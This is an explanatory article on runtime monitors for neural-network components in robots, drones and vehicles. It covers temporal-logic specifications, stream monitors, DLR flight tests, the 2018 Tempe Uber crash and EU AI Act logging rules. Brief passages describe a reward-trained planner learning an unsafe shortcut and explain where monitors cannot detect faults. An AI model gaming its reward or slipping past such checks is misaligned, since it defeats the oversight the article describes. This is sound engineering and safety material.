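# Runtime monitors for opaque autonomous components: simpler checkers, separate hardware, and the step from logging to enforcement

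## What a runtime monitor does and why opaque components are given one

A runtime monitor is a program or device that observes another part of a system, here called the component, while it runs and checks its behaviour against a statement of what it may do. A long-established, simple example is the watchdog timer, which restarts a computer that has stopped responding. Monitoring is harder when nobody can readily inspect the component's decisions or prove them correct before use. The usual example is a neural network, a program whose behaviour comes from numerical weights that a training process has fitted to data. Neural networks now help to steer robots, vehicles and aircraft and to run AI agents. The monitor compares the component's outputs with the rules, leaving its internals alone, and then records the result, warns someone or intervenes.

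For example, an inspection robot in a nuclear plant drives between cells (shielded rooms that hold radioactive material) and photographs the equipment. Its planner is a neural network that takes in camera images and other sensor readings and outputs the next movement command. The plant's engineers cannot say in general why the planner picks one route over another, but they can state rules the robot must follow. Rule 1 is that the robot never enters a restricted cell without prior clearance. Rule 2 is that the robot can always stop before the nearest obstacle.

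This robot is invented, though similar real projects exist. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, a workshop report by Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026), describes a project that chose an AgileX Scout mini robot for routine inspections around radioactive material. The proposed design has a safety system that works in parallel with the robot's controls and is physically separate from them.

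### Why a learned component is hard to check

*Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Luckcuck, 2021) compares how well two broad approaches to building decision-making software can be reviewed. In symbolic AI, people write down facts and rules that the program reasons from, so a reviewer can read the rules. Machine learning draws its knowledge from large amounts of data instead. This makes it suitable for problems where nobody can spell out how to reach a good decision, but it also means a reviewer has only weights to examine, with no written rules to assess.

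Luckcuck lists some ways such a component can fail. It may fit its training data too closely and do badly on real data. It may meet a case that was not in its training data. Or, if it learned by collecting rewards, a badly written reward may have taught it to do something unsafe. If the planner were rewarded for photographs per hour, for example, it might learn to take a short cut through a restricted cell.

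Testing cannot be relied on to find all these faults, because there are too many possible inputs to try them all. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels, far smaller than anything an inspection camera would deliver, holds 3,072 numbers. With 256 levels each, there are about 10^7398 different pictures. *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems*, a survey by Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues (2019), makes the general point that testing and simulation examine only part of what a program can do, and so cannot support reliable claims about all of it. Field trials can also injure people and wreck the robot.

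Simulation is still useful. The survey cites a study of one robot in which a crude simulation could reproduce all but one of the 33 bugs found in a field test. That count includes only known bugs, so it doesn't show how many the field test missed.

The other route is formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program meets a precise requirement for every input in some range. It has a good record on conventional software, but for neural networks it "remains an open problem", according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), the report on an annual contest between proof tools. Each task in the contest consists of a network, a requirement and a time limit. In a typical task, the tool tries to prove that the network's classification of a picture stays the same no matter how each pixel varies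 within a small range.

The previous year's report, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), describes a benchmark that used vision transformers, a type of network common in current image recognition. Because these are so hard to verify, the benchmark's designers cut them down to two or three layers and fewer than 80,000 weights, and the reduced networks classified only about 60% of ordinary test pictures correctly. Another benchmark included a network with 138 million weights, but its requirements concerned small changes to particular pictures, in some cases to a single pixel. Such a proof is useful, but it is much weaker than a proof that a robot will not hit anything.

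Another obstacle, which better proof tools would not remove, is that somebody has to write the requirement down. Farrell and colleagues give "avoid collisions with pedestrians" as an example of a property that is difficult even to define for a system that learns. The planner receives pixels, and nobody has a formula that identifies which pixels make up an obstacle.

### What is gained by checking each output

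Verification before use has to show that, in every situation x the robot might ever meet, the planner's command f(x) lies in S(x), the set of commands the rules permit there. Here x includes the relevant history, such as which clearances the robot has received. A monitor only has to check whether f(x) lies in S(x) for the current x, and by then the planner has already computed f(x).

The cost of that check depends on the rule and hardly at all on the planner. For Rule 1 the monitor keeps a list of clearances and looks up the cell that the robot is about to enter. This takes the same effort whether the planner has a thousand weights or a billion. Nor does the monitor need a definition of an obstacle in pixels, provided that some other sensor supplies the distance to the nearest solid thing. (The problem has partly moved to that sensor, which had better be right.)

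The second gain concerns the world outside the robot. According to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), verification holds relative to models and assumptions that designers fix in advance, but the systems operate in surroundings that nobody can anticipate completely. Luckcuck calls the difference between the design-time model and the real world the reality gap. For example, a proof that the robot always stops in time may assume a dry floor. If a pipe leaks onto the floor, the robot can slide into a wall even though the proof is valid.

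A monitor can check whether an assumption behind a proof holds at runtime. Luckcuck describes an autonomous vehicle whose designers proved, on a model, that it always keeps a safe distance from other vehicles. On the road, a monitor compares the surroundings with that model, and if another vehicle is closer than the model allows, the autonomous vehicle goes into a safe stop.

Farrell and colleagues report tests of monitors on a robotic arm for catching debris in orbit, both in simulation and on a physical testbed. The system had 20 written requirements. The monitors detected faults that the researchers had injected, and the experiments also showed that requirements that had looked satisfied in simulation ran up against the limits of the hardware. The tests covered only one system with injected faults, so they are evidence that monitors can catch such faults but provide little evidence of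 how often monitors miss them.

Proof and monitoring can also be combined. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) covers neural controllers that come with a certificate, a mathematical function meant to show that the system stays within a safe region. The certificate is often itself a neural network, so it needs to be verified too. The proposed monitor does this during operation, over a short stretch ahead, so that a fail-safe can start before the system leaves the region.

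### The recommendation in the 2021 white paper

In *Principles for the Development and Assurance of Autonomous Systems for Safe Use*, three academics and three staff of the Office for Nuclear Regulation, the UK's nuclear safety regulator, turn this reasoning into advice for developers (Luckcuck, Fisher, Dennis and colleagues, 2021). They first ask developers to limit the number of components that are difficult to analyse. They accept that some will remain, because developers often use them precisely because they can find unexpected solutions. For those, they suggest a monitor that checks the component's outputs against its expected behaviour. When the two differ, the monitor can log the event, alert a user or operator, or trigger an automatic remedy.

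They add that a monitor of the last kind "could be considered runtime enforcement". Enforcement means changing or blocking behaviour during the run so that whatever takes effect obeys the rules. The "could" seems right because a monitor may act too late. If it halts the robot two metres inside a restricted cell rather than at the door, it has responded to a breach of Rule 1 instead of enforcing it.

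Expected behaviour can be described in a formal specification, which states what is permitted in a notation with one exact meaning. It can also be described in what the white paper calls a more traditional software artefact, which could be as simple as a hand-written range check. The term "runtime verification" applies only when the specification is formal, so it excludes much useful monitoring.

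According to the paper, a key feature of the monitor is that it should be simpler and more analysable than the component, since otherwise nobody could check either of them. The paper says more tentatively that it "may be appropriate" to run the monitor on a separate machine, so that one hardware error does not affect both.

The document's advice on monitors varies in strength. The passage on pairing says only that a monitor may be possible. A later list of operating principles says that where developers use unpredictable components such as machine learning, verifiably correct monitors should enforce the goal, ethical and safety properties laid down in the design. The later, firmer version applies to a planner like the robot's. Both passages are guidance, meant to add to existing standards. The document argues for this guidance from engineering principle and presents no measurements comparing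 the performance of monitored and unmonitored robots.

### Traces, verdicts and kinds of rule

The monitor checks a trace, the time-ordered record of the events or values that reach it. Suppose cells 4 and 7 are both restricted. A short trace from the robot might be: leaves the dock, receives clearance for cell 4, enters cell 4, leaves cell 4, enters cell 7. The monitor compares the trace with the specification and returns a verdict on the trace so far.

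A verdict can be satisfied, violated or not yet decided. *Runtime Verification* (Bollig, 2026), a set of lecture notes, explains that the third is unavoidable because systems of this kind are usually meant to run forever, and the monitor only has the events so far. After the first four events of the trace above, Rule 1 is not yet decided, because it has not been broken but still could be. At the fifth event the robot enters cell 7 without clearance, so the verdict becomes violated, and no later behaviour can change that.

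The English wording of Rule 1 leaves it unclear whether the old clearance still counts if the robot goes back into cell 4 an hour later. To write the rule in a formal notation, such as temporal logic, which has operators for "always" and "eventually", the engineers have to choose one reading.

Both of the robot's rules are safety properties, which require that something bad never happens, and any violation can be detected at a definite moment. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, such as the robot returning to its dock. *Topological Run-time Monitoring for Complex Systems* (2019) notes that a finite trace can show that a safety property has failed but cannot properly decide a liveness property. A robot that has been out for ten hours may still return in the eleventh. Engineers who want a usable alarm can add a deadline, because "returns within two hours" is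 a safety property whose violation can be detected when the two hours are up.

Rule 2 is a slightly awkward safety property because it concerns what the robot could do. No event in the trace records whether the robot is able to stop, so the monitor has to infer this from speed, distance and an assumption about the brakes. If that assumption is wrong, the monitor's verdict can be wrong too.

A monitor can work offline or online. In offline checking, the system writes a log that the monitor reads after the run. According to *A Survey of Runtime Monitoring Instrumentation Techniques* (2017), this adds little overhead to the running system beyond the logging. Online checking happens during the run and adds unavoidable overhead, which Luckcuck counts in memory, processor time and possibly network traffic. For Rule 1, an offline check in the evening would reveal that the robot had been in cell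 7. For Rule 2, it would come too late to prevent the dent and would mostly help explain it.

In the strict sense used in *Monitoring Data Minimisation* (2018), a verification monitor takes in events and returns a verdict without influencing the execution. This is true even when the checking is done online, so any ability to intervene has to be added.

### What a monitor leaves open

The verdict depends only on the trace, so it carries no information about why the component behaved as it did. Suppose two planners both keep out of cell 7. One learned in training that clearance matters. The other stays away only because the cell is far from the charging point, and it will enter once someone moves the charger. Until then, both planners can produce identical traces and receive identical verdicts.

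A verdict also doesn't prove anything about runs that have not happened. Bollig contrasts monitoring with model checking, which verifies every possible execution of a model, whereas a monitor checks only the execution it observes. A thousand missions without a violation may be a reason for confidence, but that argument is statistical and assumes that the next mission resembles the previous ones.

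Even in the current run, the monitor may be unable to detect some faults. Bollig gives small formal examples of systems in which a faulty run and a healthy run produce the same observations, so no monitor that relies on those observations can tell them apart. Similarly, if the robot's position estimate is off by one room, the robot can be in cell 7 while the trace places it in the corridor.

A monitor also depends on a specification that people have to write. According to the 2019 survey, only the monitor needs verifying once one is in place, which is far less work, but capturing every unsafe situation in advance "is extremely difficult". *AI Alignment as a Systems Problem* (2026) similarly says that passing a check on an individual step does not show that the specification was legitimate or that its assumptions about the environment hold. For example, a robot that obeys Rules 1 and 2 can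 still block a fire exit all night without triggering its monitor, because neither rule covers fire exits.

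## How a monitor checks behaviour against a formal specification

A monitor can only check a rule that it can compute, so the engineers at the nuclear plant first have to turn their two English rules into formulas. *Introduction to Runtime Verification*, by Bartocci, Falcone and colleagues, divides the job into three steps: specify the behaviour, generate a monitor from the specification, and connect the monitor to the system. Choosing which events to observe is part of the first step and limits the other two, because a formula can only use what appears in the trace.

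### From an English rule to one bit of memory

For Rule 1 (never enter a restricted cell without prior clearance), three events are enough to begin with: the robot asks for clearance ("request"), the control room grants it ("clear"), and the robot goes in ("enter"). We assume for now that there is only one restricted cell.

Each event is just a name, and other software has to produce it. Bartocci and colleagues give the example of an event called temperatureLimit, which may stand for a sensor reading of 20°C or more. For the robot, somebody has to decide whether "enter" happens when the front bumper crosses the door line or when the whole machine is inside. The formula is the same either way, but the choice changes when the monitor raises the alarm.

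The formula itself uses past-time temporal logic, whose operators look back along the trace. "Once p" is true at a step if p holds at that step or held at any earlier one. "Always" demands that something hold at every step. Rule 1 becomes:

always (enter → once clear)

This means that whenever the robot enters, clearance came at some earlier step. "Once" also covers the current step, but that makes no difference if each step carries only one event, because "clear" and "enter" can't coincide. If a step could carry several events, the engineers would have to write "once clear, as of the previous step".

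The monitor doesn't have to search the history each time. Let seen(t) be true if clearance has arrived by step t. Then

seen(t) = clear(t) or seen(t−1), with seen(0) = false

and the robot breaks the rule at step t exactly when enter(t) is true and seen(t) is false. That single bit is all the monitor has to remember about the past, whether the trace has four events or four million. Here is the trace request, enter, clear, enter:

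| Step | Event | seen | Is this step allowed? | Verdict on the trace so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | request | false | yes | not yet decided |
| 2 | enter | false | no | violated |
| 3 | clear | true | yes | violated |
| 4 | enter | true | yes | violated |

The entry at step 4 is fine in itself, but the violation at step 2 is final. Engineers who want to count breaches can have the monitor output the fourth column as well as the fifth.

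If the network delays the clearance message by a second, the monitor can receive exactly this trace even though the control room gave clearance before the robot moved. Sorting events by the time they were sent fixes this if the clocks agree, but the monitor then has to wait briefly for late messages before it gives a verdict.

A monitor generator does the same for any past-time formula over plain events. It assigns one bit to each temporal operator and updates the inner parts of the formula before the outer ones, so the work per event grows only with the length of the formula.

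Under this formula an old clearance still counts when the robot leaves the cell and comes back. For the stricter reading, the engineers can use the operator "since":

always (enter → (no leave since clear))

valid(t) = clear(t) or (valid(t−1) and not leave(t))

This still takes one bit.

The last step is to connect the monitor to the component. *Specifying Monitors for Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems* (Schirmer, 2026), a thesis from the German Aerospace Center (DLR), describes the options. Engineers can add code that publishes the events, or run extra wires to the monitor. Ideally, the signals already cross a shared network, where the monitor can listen to them. A monitor on the same computer as the component can access internal data and shares the component's clock. Moving it to a separate computer helps prevent a failure in one from affecting the other, but the monitor then has access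 to less data and timing is harder to handle.

### Rules about quantities

Signal temporal logic can express Rule 2 (the robot can always stop before the nearest obstacle) while keeping useful information that a true-or-false event would discard. Each basic condition in this logic is a function f of the current readings, and the condition is true when f is zero or more. For Rule 2, f is the distance to the nearest obstacle minus the robot's stopping distance, which depends on its speed and brakes.

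Suppose the rule is that a robot must always have room to stop. Three successive readings put an obstacle 3.0, 2.1 and 1.4 metres away, while the robot needs 1.2, 1.2 and 1.5 metres to stop, so the margins are +1.8, +0.9 and −0.1 metres. The value of the "always" rule is the smallest margin so far, which is the only margin the monitor has to store. The rule fails at the third reading, by ten centimetres. A true-or-false monitor would have given the same answer for the first two readings, although the margin halved between them.

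The other operators work similarly. "And" takes the smaller of two values, "or" takes the larger, "not" flips the sign, and "eventually" takes the largest value over time. Schirmer proves that the sign of the final number agrees with the ordinary true-or-false verdict.

One of Schirmer's examples is a drone that has to get within 2 metres of a position 20 metres behind a ship and stay within that range for six consecutive time steps. Here f is 2 metres minus the drone's distance from that position. The calculation takes the smallest value of f in each run of six steps and then the largest of those results, so the answer measures how close the drone's best attempt came. When a formula combines different quantities, somebody has to put them on a common scale first, because "0.9 metres to spare" and "4 degrees to spare" can't be compared directly.

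### Rules that never get a final verdict

Suppose the plant adds a rule that every alarm is eventually acknowledged. Like the robot's return to its dock, this is a liveness property, so a finite trace cannot prove a violation. It cannot prove that the rule holds either, because a later alarm may never be acknowledged. A monitor may give a final verdict only if that verdict would hold for every possible continuation of the trace, so the monitor for this rule reports "not yet decided" for as long as it runs.

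Researchers call such a rule non-monitorable. Schirmer describes a partial remedy that splits the undecided verdict into "presumably true" and "presumably false". The alarm rule would be presumably false while an alarm is waiting and presumably true otherwise. These verdicts show whether an alarm is waiting, but not how long it has waited.

The full remedy is again to set a deadline. For "every alarm is acknowledged within 60 seconds", the monitor starts a timer at each alarm and reports a violation if the timer runs out before the alarm is acknowledged. As with Rule 1, the monitor still can never report that the rule is satisfied while the plant keeps running. Someone also has to justify the 60-second limit.

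### What the languages can express and what they cost

Checking Rule 1 needed few computing resources, partly because the rule was simple. Among the main families of specification language, the more expressive ones need more resources to monitor.

| Language | Typical rule | Memory | Work per event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past-time temporal logic | no entry before clearance | one bit per temporal operator | grows with the formula |
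| Temporal logic with deadlines | acknowledgement within 60 seconds | grows with the deadline, at worst | grows with the formula and the open deadlines |
| First-order (data-carrying) logic | no entry to cell c before clearance for cell c | grows with the number of different values | at least one lookup, more if the rule compares values |
| Stream-based language | altitude stays within 50 metres of its two-minute average | fixed, under conditions given below | one calculation per equation |

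Temporal logic over plain events cannot distinguish clearance for cell 4 from clearance for cell 7 unless each cell has its own event names. A first-order language lets events carry data, so the rule can begin "for every cell c". The monitor then keeps one bit for each cell. This takes little memory in a plant with forty cells, but if every alarm has a new serial number, memory use grows without limit unless the monitor can delete its records of old alarms.

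In RTLola, a stream-based language that can also carry data, the engineer states when the monitor should start tracking a new value and when it should drop it. One of Schirmer's specifications starts a timer for each new waypoint on a drone's route and deletes the timer when the drone arrives. *A Tutorial on Stream-based Monitoring* (2025) uses the example of a drone in shared airspace. Its monitor has to detect other aircraft that might cross the drone's path, and the engineer can't fix the number of those aircraft in advance.

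Stream-based languages treat each sensor as a column of values and define further columns by equations, rather like a spreadsheet. In the notation of Lola, the language from which RTLola grew, Rule 1 looks roughly like this:

```
output seen := clear or seen[-1, false]
trigger enter and not seen
```

The expression `seen[-1, false]` means the previous value of `seen`, or false if there is none. So this is the same one-bit update, but the engineer has written it directly.

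The advantage shows in rules that need arithmetic. One such rule is that after a command to climb, the altimeter must show three rising readings in a row within a second. In temporal logic, other code first has to work out whether the altitude has risen three times and pass the answer in as an event. Schirmer's RTLola version does everything in three lines, while an equivalent in ordinary pseudo-code takes 42 lines and a separate timer thread. Schirmer wrote both, so the comparison illustrates the difference without measuring it, but the longer version plausibly has more room for bugs.

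A Lola monitor needs a fixed amount of memory if no equation depends on values arbitrarily far in the future. A tool checks this before the run by tracing which streams refer to which. It also rejects circular definitions, such as a stream defined as its own current value.

A monitor can compute an average over a sliding window without keeping the individual readings. For a two-minute average that updates every second, it can store 120 pairs, each with the sum and count of one second's readings, and combine them. A median can't be computed from such summaries, because any earlier reading in the window might turn out to be the middle one. Schirmer therefore advises against functions like the median in flight, though they are fine for studying logs afterwards.

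No single specification language covers everything, and Schirmer acknowledges that most of the tools are academic, the languages keep changing, and engineers don't normally learn them.

### Monitors on a vehicle's network

Car makers often buy components whose code they cannot see or alter, so they cannot add instructions that report events. In *A Case Study on Runtime Monitoring of an Autonomous Research Vehicle*, Kane, Chowdhury and colleagues instead use a monitor that reads the messages components send over the vehicle's internal network. The monitor turns these messages into true-or-false statements about the vehicle, and an algorithm called EgMon checks the statements against temporal logic formulas that include deadlines. EgMon is "eager", meaning that it looks for a violation as early as it can instead of waiting for each deadline to pass.

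EgMon found violations of several safety requirements in logs from the vehicle's tests. For the dissertation *Runtime Monitoring for Safety-Critical Embedded Systems* (2015), Kane also replayed network logs at their original speed to an embedded version of the monitor, to show that it could keep up. A replay is a fair test of speed, but the vehicle can't react to the monitor during one. A monitor that only reads network traffic will also miss anything the components never send.

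Daian, Manja and colleagues (2016) built a prototype called RV-ECU for the same kind of network. Its specifications can be updated after the car is sold. The developers used past recalls as case studies and suggest that a new monitoring rule could sometimes replace a costly software recall.

### Unmanned aircraft at the German Aerospace Center

The fullest public record of this kind of monitoring comes from DLR's research drones and helicopters. In *Stream Runtime Monitoring on UAS*, Adolf, Faymonville and colleagues describe about a year of work with Lola. They interviewed the engineers responsible for each part of the aircraft and wrote specifications with them. The input signals arrived 50 times a second.

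One specification detects jumps in the aircraft's GPS position. It compares how far the aircraft has moved according to GPS with how far it could have moved at its measured speed, and raises an alarm if the first exceeds the second by more than a metre. Another reports a problem if the aircraft is still off the ground after 20 seconds in its landing state.

The monitor processed recorded flights of up to 15 minutes within seconds, using less than 1.5 megabytes of memory. The team then ran it on a real flight computer connected to a simulated world. The navigation, control and mission software each ran at 50.0 cycles a second, both without monitors and with all three switched on. When the monitors processed their input in bursts of 100, the rates rose slightly, to between 50.1 and 50.3. These are averages, so they may not show an occasional late cycle.

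Adolf and colleagues found the specifications "extremely difficult and expensive" to develop, though they thought the gain in debugging and documentation was worth it.

In *RTLola Cleared for Take-Off*, Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2020) moved the monitor onto an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can configure for a particular task. They installed it on superARTIS, a large unmanned helicopter. One of their three specifications checks whether the aircraft has crossed a geofence, the boundary of the area where it may fly, by testing all 12 sides at once. The other two check the sensors, for example by comparing the GPS position with one calculated from accelerometer readings. Each specification needed at most 600 bytes of memory and about 2.1 watts at peak.

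The recorded flight path crossed the fence several times, which Baumeister and colleagues say may be due to errors in the position estimate. In another test, people pushed the aircraft by hand across an enclosed yard, and its GPS speed was off by as much as 1.5 metres per second, mostly because signals bounced off the surroundings. A geofence monitor that uses such readings without checking them can raise false alarms or miss a real crossing, so much of the specification concerns the sensors rather than the fence.

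The same language was later used in aircraft made by Volocopter, which develops electric air taxis. According to *Monitoring Unmanned Aircraft* (2024), the specification stayed stable throughout development, while each stage needed its own way of connecting the monitor. The project's main advice is to keep the specification separate from how the monitor is connected.

Schirmer's thesis adds a test flight with ten waypoints. The drone had to stay within 10 metres of its planned path, pass within 5 metres of each waypoint, and take no more than 30 seconds between waypoints. It kept to the path until the mission ended, but the monitor found that it was late at one waypoint and never came within 5 metres of the last one, although it then turned for home as if it had arrived. The drone may have cut the corner, or the 5-metre limit may have been too strict, but the monitor reports a violation in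 either case.

Specifications can also contain mistakes. Schirmer checked existing aircraft specifications with a verification tool and found critical bugs that had gone unnoticed. A 2025 "hot take" in the thesis is that offline monitoring has so far made more difference to autonomous systems than online monitoring. This fits the DLR record, in which much of the benefit came from searching logs.

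### When nobody can write the rule down

Every rule so far concerns something that an instrument can measure or a message can contain. Nobody can write a comparable formula for "this image shows a pedestrian". *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) still describes writing specifications over a network's internal numerical representation of a scene as an open challenge, and proposes a logic for doing so. In practice, perception monitors mostly check something else that tends to accompany a correct answer.

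A consistency check compares the network's output with a second source. In another of Schirmer's flight tests, a network looked for people (represented by mannequins) in a drone's camera images. A laser scanner recorded the same scene, and simple conventional software picked out objects in the scan. The monitor accepted a detection only if the scanner had found an object at the same place within the last 200 milliseconds. Schirmer shows the monitor confirming two correct detections and rejecting a false one, but gives no error rates.

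The check starts from the network's detections, so if the network misses a person altogether, the monitor has nothing to check. It also can't distinguish a person from a bin of similar size, though that may not matter much for a landing drone, which shouldn't land on either.

*Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) applies the idea to automated road vehicles by comparing different perception networks with one another. A second monitor looks for scenes unlike the training data. Both monitors detected the kinds of problem they were built for, but the evaluation was qualitative, tested each monitor separately, and did not include the automatic switch to a simpler fallback. Two networks with similar training may also make the same mistake, in which case they agree and the monitor raises no alarm.

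A confidence threshold is simpler still. Most classifiers attach a score to each answer, and the monitor rejects answers with low scores. But networks often give wrong answers very high scores.

Novelty detection rejects inputs that differ too much from the training data, on the theory that the network is less reliable there. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, measured how well this works for a network that finds the runway in pictures taken during landing. They tried three monitors:

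- The first checks from position and attitude sensors that the aircraft is within the approach for which the designers built the system. This is an ordinary rule, and engineers can verify it.
- The second measures four properties of the picture, such as brightness, and rejects extreme values.
- The third looks inside the network, at the values just before its output, and rejects patterns unlike those that accompanied correct answers in training.

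The test used 2,212 synthetic pictures of runways that were not in the training set. The network got 20.2% of them wrong under a strict standard for how closely it had to outline the runway. The figures below are percentages of all pictures.

| Monitor | Wrong answers rejected | Wrong answers let through | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.2 | 0 |
| Approach conditions | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 |
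| Picture properties | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 |
| Network internals | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 |
| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 |

Together the monitors catch 48% of the errors, but they reject 40.8% of all pictures (last column). Rejecting the same share at random would have caught about 41% of the errors. Among the pictures the monitors accept, the network is wrong 17.7% of the time, compared with 20.2% for all pictures. The monitor of network internals lowers the error rate nearly as much, to 18.1%, and rejects only about a tenth of the pictures.

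This is slightly unfair to the first monitor, which is meant to enforce the design's limits whether or not the network's answers outside them are correct. Even so, Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors reject too many good answers for use in safety-critical systems.

They also degraded the pictures on purpose. With heavy noise, the network failed on 81.6% of them, and the monitor of picture properties rejected every one, which is surely the right response. With a medium "frosted" blur, the network failed on 38.6%, and the same monitor let through about 85% of those failures, evidently because the blur kept the four properties within their normal range.

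Results like these are statistical, and they carry over to a real landing only as far as the real pictures resemble the test collection.

Some methods come with a limited mathematical guarantee. Guo and Su (2026), in *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees*, monitor networks that forecast where nearby traffic will go. Their method models how forecast errors normally vary over time and raises an alarm when the pattern changes. They prove bounds on the delay before an alarm and on the rate of false alarms, and their method reduced the delay on three real driving datasets. The bounds depend on their statistical model and do not show that any particular forecast is correct. Forecast errors are also unusually easy to measure, because each forecast can be compared moments later with where the other cars went. When a network fails to detect a pedestrian,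 evidence of the error comes too late or not at all.

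## Logging, alerting and remedial action when a check fails

A verdict changes nothing by itself. The system can record it, alert someone or take remedial action, and these responses differ above all in how long they take. A response can prevent harm in the current run only if

detection time + decision time + action time < time left before harm

Detection time starts when the component first does something that will lead to harm without intervention, and ends when the monitor produces its verdict. Decision time then runs until a program or a person has chosen a response. Action time then runs until that response has taken effect, for example until the wheels have stopped.

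Suppose the inspection robot turns towards cell 7 without clearance when it is 1 metre from the door and moving at half a metre a second. It will reach the door in 2 seconds. A monitor that checks ten times a second detects the turn within 0.1 seconds, a program can select "stop" almost at once, and the brakes might need 0.4 seconds, so the robot stops after about half a second, well short of the door. If the monitor instead sounds an alarm in the control room, and the operator takes 3 seconds to look up, understand the alarm and press a button, the robot is already inside. If the monitor only writes to a log that an engineer reads in the evening, the decision takes several hours.

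The example is slightly simplified. Rule 1 forbids entering the cell, so a monitor that checks the rule as written detects a violation only at the moment of entry, when it is too late to prevent it. The engineers have to give the monitor something earlier to check, such as a line on the floor a metre before the door or a forecast of the robot's path.

### A death in Tempe, Arizona

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, away from any crosswalk. The car was a Volvo XC90 to which Uber had added its own experimental driving system. An operator sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The table breaks down the time before the crash, based on the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System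 and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects the woman, and the system classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | The classification switches between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other" |
| 1.2 | The system predicts a collision and begins a one-second hold on braking |
| 0.2 | The hold ends, an alert sounds, and the system plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | The operator turns the steering wheel |
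| 0 | Impact at about 39 mph (63 km/h) |

Of the 5.6 seconds available, the system used 4.4 to recognise the danger and another 1.0 waiting. That left 0.2 seconds for everything else.

Uber's software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared (about 0.7 g) or a very abrupt change in braking. In an emergency, it held back the brakes for one second so that the system could check the hazard again or the operator could take over. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. The operator got no audible alert when the delay began, and the car travelled about 19 metres during it.

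After the hold, the system braked firmly only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded the alert and slowed gradually, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make a collision less severe. The NTSB accepted that a short hold might be technically reasonable in an experimental system, but found that the overall design increased the risk of testing on public roads.

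The operator was meant to be the main safeguard. Records showed that her phone was streaming a video throughout the trip, and she was looking down for about five of the last six seconds. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause of the crash, with Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its operators among the contributing factors. It estimated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the woman and start to respond, probably enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

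The Volvo also came with its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but Uber's installation switched both off whenever Uber's driving system was in control. According to the two companies, the Volvo and Uber radars used the same frequencies and could have interfered with each other, and the brake unit had no way to prioritize between two sets of commands.

Volvo later simulated the crash with its own systems switched on, using 20 variations of the woman's movement. The systems issued a warning 2.5 seconds before impact and braked 1.4 seconds before. The car avoided her in 17 variations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, and Volvo was judging its own product. However, Thatcham Research, a British organisation, re-created the crash on a closed course with a moving dummy, and a standard XC90 either avoided the dummy or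 slowed down substantially.

Uber changed its radar frequency after the crash so that the Volvo systems could stay on. It also phased out the one-second hold.

### What a log can establish

Investigators could reconstruct the crash in such detail because Uber's system had recorded the whole trip, including how it classified each object and where it expected the object to go. The Volvo's standard control units kept only 8 to 15 seconds of data from around the impact. The operator told investigators she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's log showed no alerts or entries at that time.

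For the inspection robot, a useful log would hold the trace, the verdicts, the version numbers of the planner and the specification, and the sensor readings from around each alarm, all timestamped by the same clock. An engineer can then replay the events against a corrected rule and see whether it would have raised the alarm sooner. Without the sensor readings, nobody can tell whether the planner routed the robot into cell 7 or the robot's position estimate was wrong.

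*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* lists what AI systems usually log: inputs, outputs, times, calls to software tools, model versions and errors. The paper argues that these logs aren't enough where people and AI systems share the work, because many serious failures come from confusion over who was responsible for what, or from oversight that nobody carried out. The Tempe crash fits that description. The driving system's data showed that nobody intervened until the last moment, but investigators needed the interior camera and phone records to find out why.

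Even a complete log may not be enough to identify the cause of a fault. Leucker, a computer scientist then at the Technical University of Munich, describes a design called runtime reflection that separates detecting a fault from finding its cause. One layer of software records events and a second checks them against the rules. A third collects the verdicts from all the monitors and works out the smallest set of faulty components that would explain them. A fourth attempts a repair. Leucker notes that after a fatal error, the system may only be able to store information for later study.

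A log can't prevent a failure in the run it records, but someone who reads it in time can prevent a repeat. Uber had cameras pointed at its operators, but the NTSB found that supervisors rarely watched the footage. Regular reviews of the footage could have revealed that operators were using their phones.

### Record-keeping and human oversight in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act will require logging for AI systems that it classifies as high-risk. These are systems for sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as identifying people remotely from their faces, and AI in some of the products regulated by the product-safety laws listed in Annex I.

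The EU AI Act's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime. The log must cover events that help people identify risks and substantial modifications, track the product's performance after sale, and monitor its operation. The article specifies minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, where the log must record the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result.

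The EU AI Act's *Article 14* requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The design must enable those people to interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and bring the system to a safe halt with a "stop" button or something similar. It must also enable them to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations.

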